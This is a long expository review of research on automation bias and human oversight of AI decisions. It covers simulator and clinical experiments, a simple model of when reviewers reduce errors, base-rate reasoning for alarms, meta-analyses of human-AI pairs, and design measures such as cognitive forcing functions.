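The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, while the crew of the Vincennes overlooked a correct reading. Psychologists have studied both kinds of mistake. Much of the early work used simulated cockpits to study why people accept wrong output.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. Some pilots had an automated checklist that wrongly recommended shutting down the healthy engine, and 75% of them did so. Of the pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

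*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights each, and each flight lasted just over eight minutes. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch several gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

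Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right. Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the average results:

| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
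|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no announcement | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 (implied by the total) |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (errors of omission), while those without it missed 3% of the same events. The students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (errors of commission), and only one of them followed none, even though the gauge or map that contradicted the instruction was on the same screen.

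They still did better overall, because the 88 right instructions prevented more mistakes than the 12 failures caused.

### Attention and the effort of checking

One proposed cause is limited attention. A student busy with a joystick cannot watch every gauge, and an aid that announces problems makes it seem safe to look away. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) used this idea to connect automation complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately.

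They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and argued that automation bias depends partly on the same process. Someone who has stopped looking at the gauges will miss a problem that the aid doesn't flag, and will also follow a wrong instruction that the gauges contradict. The habit strengthens because looking away has no bad consequences as long as the aid works.

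To test this, researchers need to know what people looked at before they decided. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check each diagnosis against the system's readings. Each reading was hidden until a participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the software could record what each person had checked.

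In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked all the readings they needed, and few people who had checked everything made the mistake. This supports the attention account. But Manzey and colleagues also found signs that some people saw the contradictory reading and discounted it, and that others opened it without taking in what it showed.

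Competition between tasks cannot be the whole explanation. In a 2017 review of the research, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias even in people who had a computer's help with a single task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart trace.

The effort of checking may explain such cases. In another experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice. The students with advice also looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistakes. They may have been saving effort because the system seemed to have done the work already.

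### Trust, belief and responsibility

People also learn to trust a system that keeps being right. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

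The drop shows how strongly the suggestions influenced the radiologists, but not how much the first ten suggestions contributed, because every radiologist saw those. The life-support experiments give more direct evidence about learned trust. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

Some people trust a machine before they have used it. When Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked participants to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would do, most expected the automated aid to do much better. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, players saw a record of another player's past choices and decided whether to cooperate. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% of those who received advice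 to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from an expert.

People can make these errors without trusting the aid highly, however. On average, Skitka's students thought their aid caught 81% of events, when it caught 94%. Trust did matter, because students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but most students still followed wrong instructions.

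The last proposed cause is diffused responsibility, in which people make less effort because they feel that someone or something else is doing the job. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered the question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

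People may pass responsibility to a colleague as well as to a machine. In a second experiment in Skitka's report, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The pairs made about as many errors as the students flying alone, even though both members had to monitor the instruments. Each may have relied on the other, or the co-pilots may have been busy with multiplication problems that the experimenters had also given them.

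### A trial with trained doctors

The cockpit aid gave students short instructions they could not avoid seeing, whereas a doctor can choose whether to consult a chatbot and gets an argument as well as an answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong advice affects such doctors, using 44 participants in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

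The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, along with their usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the model's unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

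The main score covered more than the final answer. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), explains that doctors earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each, for their leading diagnosis and for the next steps they proposed. Three doctors who did not know which group a participant was in marked the answers. The preprint gives these results:

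| Score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three, where the unadjusted difference would be about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the leading diagnosis.

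Some of that gap may not be automation bias. The trial had no group without AI, so it compared wrong advice with right advice. A doctor who rejected a planted error and solved the case alone would still have lacked the help the other group received. A larger American study did measure clinicians' accuracy without AI. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reports that accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Clinicians can therefore be less accurate with wrong advice than with none, though the Pakistani trial cannot show by how much.

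The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it also doesn't show that the training was useless. It was small, and the doctors worked from written cases, without a patient to question or examine. The advice contained errors in half the cases, which is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate. Fewer errors would do less harm overall, but might also make doctors less alert to each one. Sheikh, Alizai and colleagues, from the same group, have since tested a nudge intended to match doctors' scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

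### Bias, saved effort or wrongful deference

Researchers disagree about the main cause of these errors. Skitka and Mosier call the effect a bias because people use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information. They attribute it mainly to a general tendency to avoid mental effort. Others, including Parasuraman and Manzey, put more weight on excessive trust in the system.

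Accepting an AI's output without checking it can be sensible. Suppose an AI checks prescriptions and gets one in 200 wrong, and a pharmacist who spends a minute on each result catches 80% of the errors. Catching one error then takes 250 minutes of work on average. If the AI gets only one in 10,000 wrong, it takes more than 200 hours. A check is worth making if the chance of an error, multiplied by the chance of catching it and by the harm it would do, outweighs the effort of checking. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki similarly argued in 2000 that an operator who divides attention among many instruments as well as possible will still miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent.

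This defence is weaker when checking is easy, as it was for the students, who only had to glance at a gauge. The person who saves the effort is also often not the one who suffers from the error, so a pharmacist can save time by skipping a check while the patient bears the risk.

Jovchevski and colleagues are more concerned with what is morally wrong with automation bias. A person who doesn't look at the available evidence may be negligent. When a person has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway, Jovchevski and colleagues object to the deference itself, which is treating the machine's judgement as better simply because it comes from the machine. They argue that this deference weakens people's ability to act on their own beliefs and to see themselves as entitled to decide, and that it conflicts with a duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. They accept that deference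 can be reasonable when a system is much better than people at something people cannot check.

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38.

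Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust in a system is excessive depends on the system's actual performance, regardless of how confident the user is. They are answering the objection that an expert who feels unsure may be right to defer to a system that has done well before. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy but defers to an AI, despite knowing that its data underrepresents such applicants. Deferring would be a mistake even though the officer was unsure.

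The example shows that doubt doesn't always excuse deferring. It doesn't settle the pathologists' case, because it depends on the officer knowing about a specific weakness in the system. Even a sensible policy of deferring will produce some bad results, so the 38 wrong changes don't prove that the experts were irrational. Chance could easily explain why there were more wrong changes than improvements, of which there were 29.

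Better evidence would come from experiments that separate the explanations:

- **Records of what people looked at.** Clicks or eye movements can show whether someone missed the contrary evidence or saw it and followed the machine anyway. Memory is a poor substitute. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present.
- **Changes in error rates, stakes and the cost of checking.** People who are saving effort sensibly should check more when errors become commoner or more harmful, or when checking gets easier.
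- **Known reliability at the moment of decision.** In later studies, Skitka told people how reliable a computer and a gauge each were, with figures of 99%, 80% or 50%. Someone who follows the less reliable computer when both readings are in plain view is not saving the effort of looking.
- **Confidence before the advice.** If only unsure experts switch, deference is easier to defend than if confident experts switch too.

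The results suggest that no single explanation covers every case. In the life-support experiments, most people who went wrong had not checked, whereas the players in Klingbeil's game had formed their own judgement but gave it up when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. Experiments can measure how common each pattern is, but whether deference is wrong also depends on what a pilot or doctor owes to other people.

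### When people ignore good advice

People also reject output that is right. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse". Disuse often begins with false alarms. If an alarm detects 95% of emergencies and goes off wrongly in 2% of normal checks, and there is one emergency in every 1,000 checks, it will sound falsely about 20 times for each real emergency it detects. Staff who respond slowly because they assume an alarm is false will be right about 95% of the time, but they will also respond slowly to the real emergencies.

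One person can make both mistakes with the same device. A nurse who ignores a monitor's frequent alarms may still take its silence to mean that the patient is well.

A single visible mistake can have a similar effect. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to avoid or override an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it is clearly more accurate than human judgement. In the best-known experiments, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake.

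This can be consistent with the finding that people expect machines to do better than humans, because people may start with high expectations and lower them sharply after an error. Manzey and colleagues likewise found that failures had a stronger effect on participants than a run of good performance. The effect of an error may also depend on how people interpret it. In Dzindolet's research, participants trusted an aid more after learning why it might make mistakes, even though the experimenters had told them it had made twice as many errors as they had.

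### What makes each failure likelier

People are more likely to accept wrong output when the system has been right for a long time, when they have other work to do and when checking takes effort. For example, a user who has approved hundreds of harmless commands from an agent may accept a wrong one because they have learned that approval is nearly always safe. In an experiment with pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail, wrong information from an aid led to worse decisions than having no aid, and the harm was greater if the aid also recommended what to do. People are more likely to reject correct output after frequent false alarms or an obvious error.

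Expertise gives some protection, but not consistently. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than the novices, though they still got more than half of those scans wrong. In the 1998 simulator study, experienced pilots were more likely than less experienced ones to make errors of omission. An expert knows more about what to check, but may check less after seeing the system work correctly for years.

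Time pressure did not make Rosbach's pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were much further off than without the pressure. Removing the pressure may not solve the problem. Stein considers reviews of nuclear safety documents, which can last months. Reviewers have time to think, must justify their conclusions in writing and pass their work to other reviewers. But over the years they may get used to a reliable AI, or each may assume that someone else has checked its output. Stein's forecast draws on other fields because regulators have so far made little use of AI in such reviews.

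Feeling accountable seems to help people avoid errors when they use automation. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so the feeling itself may not have prevented errors.

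Some forms of accountability give people a reason to follow a system's output even if they don't believe it. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted that software could reliably predict whether an offender would reoffend, but they preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. American doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, may attract attention as "overprescribers" and could lose their licences.

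## When a person and an AI together make fewer errors

Reviewing an AI's output reduces errors only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. A short calculation shows when that happens.

### A simple model

Suppose that an AI sorts scans into "cancer" and "no cancer" and that a person reviews every result. Three numbers describe the pair:

- *e* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong.
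- *c* is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of the AI's right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

The errors that remain are the wrong outputs the reviewer let through and the right outputs the reviewer spoiled:

pair's error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The AI alone errs at rate e, so review helps only if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·f. Take a reviewer who corrects 40% of the AI's errors and overturns 1% of its right outputs, and give that reviewer 10,000 cases from each of two AI systems:

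| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI alone | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 200 | 40 |
| Right outputs the reviewer overturns | 95 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 395 (3.95%) | 159 (1.59%) |

The reviewer prevents 105 errors in the first case but adds 59 in the second, despite being just as careful, because the better AI leaves fewer errors to correct. With this reviewer, the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 2.4%.

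A correction rate of 40% is realistic for some tasks. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the extreme case, the AI makes no errors and the pair's error rate is f. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. They asked people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a system that was right about all 160 pairs. The participants knew the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier faces, but none of them judged all 160 pairs correctly.

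The model assumes that there are only two possible answers, so overturning a wrong output always produces a right one. In practice, a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one. The model also treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that c and f stay the same regardless of which AI the person reviews or how often it errs.

### Unequal harm

Suppose the AI's errors are missed tumours and the reviewer's errors are unnecessary callbacks. If a missed tumour does k times as much harm as a callback, review reduces harm when k·e·c > (1 − e)·f. For the AI that errs in 1% of cases, k has to be at least 2.5.

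In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied radiologists' decisions about chest X-rays and estimated that the radiologists typically treated a missed finding as twice as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the review in the example would still do slightly more harm than good. For a dangerous cancer, many people would choose a much higher ratio, and the review would then be worthwhile.

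When one kind of error does more harm than another, that can also be a reason against having a person review the AI's output. If the AI correctly recommends a callback and the reviewer cancels it, the reviewer has caused the more harmful error.

### People and AI failing on the same cases

A reviewer is most useful if the AI's mistakes are easy for a person to see. Suppose an AI misses 10% of the faults in a machine and an inspector working alone misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 2% of faults go undetected by both. If the inspector misses every fault that the AI misses, 10% go undetected, the same as with the AI alone.

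*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for measuring how often the person, the AI or both detect a problem, and how much their errors overlap. On this view, even a mediocre AI can make work safer if it catches problems that a tired person overlooks.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of similar faces that four commercial face recognition algorithms had wrongly matched, to measure how much the choice of AI matters. The algorithms were about equally accurate, but on the hardest pairs, the rate at which people missed the errors varied nearly twofold depending on which algorithm had made them. A border agency that compared only the algorithms' accuracy would not know which one worked best with its officers.

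Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

An AI's output can also make a person's errors more like the AI's. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, considers engineers who review an AI-written list of hazards for a robot that cares for elderly people. The list might cover mechanical faults and collisions but leave out how someone with dementia could react to the robot. Engineers busy checking the listed hazards may never think of the missing one. Siddique's argument is a formal model, not an experiment. This kind of error is hard to capture with c, because an omission gives the reviewer no wrong statement to correct.

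### Why reviewers catch fewer errors as errors become rare

Reviewers may look less carefully, or demand stronger evidence, when they seldom find anything. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in breast cancer screening. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

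The radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits a pattern that *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes in airport screeners and drivers.

People who oversee AI agents seem to react to recent errors in a similar way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants caught a hidden defect in an agent's work more often when it came immediately after a visible failure. A single correct result in between weakened the effect.

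A reviewer who seldom objects will also overturn fewer right answers. In the mammography experiment, false alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, though this could be due to chance. In the model, review reduces errors only if the ratio of c (the share of wrong outputs corrected) to f (the share of right outputs overturned) exceeds 19 when the AI errs in 5% of cases, or 99 when it errs in 1%. If c falls to 20% with the more accurate AI, review does net harm once the reviewer overturns more than about one in 500 right outputs.

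The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Edakoth and colleagues compared false matches that the algorithms made at looser and stricter security settings. Reviewers missed 8.5% of those from the loosest setting and 21% from the strictest. Everyone saw the same mix of pairs, so the rarity of false matches cannot explain the increase. The stricter settings had already removed the mistakes that were easy to spot and left pairs of people who looked very much alike.

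The same reviewers accepted only 67% of true matches, so f was 33%. At that rate, review would reduce errors only if roughly 30% or more of the algorithm's matches were wrong. But f should be much lower for ordinary travellers, because the researchers chose the least similar photographs of the same person and counted "not sure" as a rejection.

Employers can try to keep reviewers alert by paying for good performance. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep them alert increases as the AI gets more accurate.

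### Alarms for rare events

An AI can have a low error rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that an alarm detects 95% of dangerous conditions (its *sensitivity*) and stays silent in 95% of safe cases (its *specificity*), and that the danger is present once in 1,000 cases. In 100,000 cases, it gives these results:

| | Danger present | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
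| Alarm sounds | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Alarm stays silent | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because this alarm is right in 95% of cases and one that never sounded would be right in 99.9%.

A nurse who hears ten such alarms a day will hear a real one only about every five days, but the danger is still almost 19 times more likely when the alarm sounds. Responding is worthwhile if ignoring a real danger would do more than about 53 times as much harm as an unnecessary response. A brief look at the patient is easily justified when the danger is a cardiac arrest, but emergency surgery based on the alarm alone would not be.

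An alarm is more likely to be correct when an independent check confirms it. Suppose the nurse's own examination is also 95% sensitive and 95% specific, and its errors are unrelated to the alarm's. When both indicate danger, the danger is real about 27% of the time. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is strong enough to justify treatment, but the two together are. If the nurse only looks at the same faulty sensor, the second opinion adds nothing and the probability stays at 1.9%.

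### Measuring how people use advice

The model's c and f describe what a reviewer does to the AI's output. They do not show whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that do, both of which require the person to record a judgement before seeing the advice:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice in which the person ends up right.
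- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice in which the person stays right.

Here is an invented example with 200 yes-or-no decisions:

| First judgement | AI's advice | Cases | Person ends up right | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | None |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | RAIR = 30/40 = 75% |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 | RSR = 12/20 = 60% |
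| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | None |
| Total | | 200 | 162 | |

Neither measure includes the cases where the person and the AI agree from the start.

In this example, the person alone is right in 70% of cases, the AI alone in 80% and the pair in 81%. The person corrected the AI's wrong advice in 12 cases and replaced its right advice with a wrong answer in 10. Someone who always knew when to follow the AI would reach 90%, because the person and the AI were each wrong on their own in the other 10%.

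Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures in an experiment with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The researchers chose the reviews so that half the AI's advice was wrong. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, so people mostly kept their first answer whether or not the advice was right.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples helped people accept right advice, which raised RAIR, but also led them to accept more wrong advice, which lowered RSR. A single score could hide this pattern. Raees and Papangelis caution that little research has examined whether such measures are valid across fields.

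### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

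| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – on decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – on creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

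On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. This loss appeared in decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the pair did better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most of the safety-critical work that researchers have studied, such as reading scans or responding to alarms, consists of decisions.

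Two tasks from one experiment show why the pair's result depends on the person. The AI was 73% accurate on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overruling the AI.

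Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone sets a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which will do better on its own cases. The results also varied greatly between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments divided the task into separate parts for the person and the AI. The average loss is therefore weak evidence about arrangements in which each handles the parts it does better.

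### Why AI predictions did not help radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues investigated what goes wrong when an expert combines an AI's prediction with other evidence. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality, or with both. The researchers judged the readings against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

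The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their estimates.

The average hid both gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and hurt when it was unsure. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never expect to do worse with more of it, so the radiologists must have been making mistakes in how they used the predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues identified two.

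The first mistake was giving the AI's evidence too little weight. The researchers worked with odds, in which a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, and used this equation:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

Someone who weighs independent evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own assessment (d). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 20% likely, and the AI then supplies new evidence that should multiply the odds by nine. The correct probability is now 69%, but a radiologist with these weights arrives at about 34%.

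The radiologists' second mistake was treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and the AI gives a 30% probability of disease. That is high compared with the average patient, so the radiologist raises the estimate. But if the AI usually gives 60% to X-rays with such a shadow, 30% is a reason to lower it. In 22.5% of readings, a radiologist who ignored this overlap would change the estimate in the wrong direction, and the radiologists' estimates got worse in those cases.

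These radiologists underused the AI on average, whereas many people in the automation bias experiments followed automated advice too readily. The findings are compatible because people can give a system too little weight overall and still follow it when they shouldn't.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray. The best policy usually assigned it to the AI alone or to the radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. When they treated a missed diagnosis as serious enough, a person took part in 51% of the readings, mostly without seeing the prediction.

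The experiment tested one image classifier that displayed only probabilities, and the radiologists had only brief training with it, so the policy is not a general rule against assistance. In the MASAI trial, radiologists who could see the AI's risk scores found more cancers with fewer readings. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to generative AI, which can answer questions and discuss its reasons.

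### What newer models change

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their meta-analysis using only experiments on generative AI. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. A person and an AI together again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This shortfall looks larger than in the earlier analysis, but the confidence intervals overlap.

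Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments were not designed to isolate the effect of dividing the work, so other features of those tasks may explain the difference.

The finding that pairs fall short comes from the 171 results that included the AI's performance on its own. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models it covers are probably behind the best current ones.

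Individual experiments still find that AI improves people's work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for default judgments (court rulings against defendants who had not responded) met the legal requirements. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. That gain is useful if the law requires a person to decide, but it doesn't show that a person with the assistant would outperform the assistant alone.

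Amin and colleagues explain in theory how the best arrangement between a person and an AI could change as the AI improves. In their model, the AI's advice helps by adding information to what the person knows, but the person's mistakes in using it do harm. If the person and the AI rely on much of the same evidence, a weak AI can worsen the person's performance and a somewhat stronger one can improve it. As the AI improves further, it eventually performs best alone, unless people also learn to use it better.

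### Should the person be removed?

Some people conclude that experts should stop reviewing an AI's decisions once it is more accurate than they are. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out a criticism much like Bainbridge's, that people have to check a system that is meant to outperform them.

The argument is correct that a reviewer can make results worse, and that a reviewer who catches almost nothing gives a false sense of safety. But it compares the AI with a person, when the relevant comparison is between the AI alone and the AI with review. An AI can be better than a person and still be worse than the pair, as in the example with 70%, 80% and 81%. The meta-analyses suggest that the AI alone often does better than the pair too, at least on the tasks in the experiments.

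Test results may leave out unfamiliar cases, however. Suppose that an AI errs in 1% of routine cases but in half of the unfamiliar ones, such as patients with a new disease, and that 2% of cases are unfamiliar. The reviewer catches 40% of routine errors and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, because those look odd to a person, and overturns 1% of right outputs throughout. In 10,000 cases, the totals are:

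| Arrangement | Errors |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 198 |
| Person reviews everything | 177 |
| Person reviews only unfamiliar cases | 119 |

A test with only routine cases would have favoured removing the reviewer, which would have led to 21 more errors. It is best to have the reviewer check only the unfamiliar cases, but those cases have to be identified first, and an AI that is confidently wrong about a case will not pass it on. The reviewer also has to stay good at handling rare cases, which Bainbridge thought unlikely without regular practice.

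An average error rate also doesn't show whether many failures will happen together. If 100 hospitals use the same AI, an update that makes it miss one kind of tumour affects all of them at once. Human reviewers share some weaknesses with the AI, but they are less likely to all start making a new mistake on the same day. A second AI could check the output instead, but only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first.

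Removing the reviewer may also increase the number of cases the system handles. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, so it approves 50% more harmful applications.

Finally, someone has to answer for the results, but this does not require a person to review every case. A hospital could make a named doctor responsible for choosing the system, auditing a sample of its decisions and switching it off if they get worse. By contrast, a reviewer with ten seconds per scan may get the blame for an error they had no realistic chance to prevent.

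## Measures that help people check an AI's advice

Hospitals and software designers can change a reviewer's task so that the AI's mistakes are easier to catch. A good measure raises the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct (*c* in the earlier model) without too much of an increase in the share of right outputs they overturn (*f*). A measure that only makes reviewers more suspicious raises both, which can do more harm than good if the AI is usually right.

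### Deciding first, or waiting

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a quick decision to make the person think about it. Medicine used these before AI, in forms such as checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, or a rule that the doctor must explicitly exclude an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the first experiment that used them specifically to reduce overreliance on AI.

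In the experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions and correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of meals.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, with or without a statement of the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs. They had to decide first and could then revise their answer, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button if they wanted to see it. The results for finding the main source of carbohydrate were:

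| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall, the designs made no significant difference. People using them seem to have rejected some good advice too. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right they gave the right answer about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether making people wait works better than making them decide first.

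Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a designer who chooses by user satisfaction may pick a less safe design.

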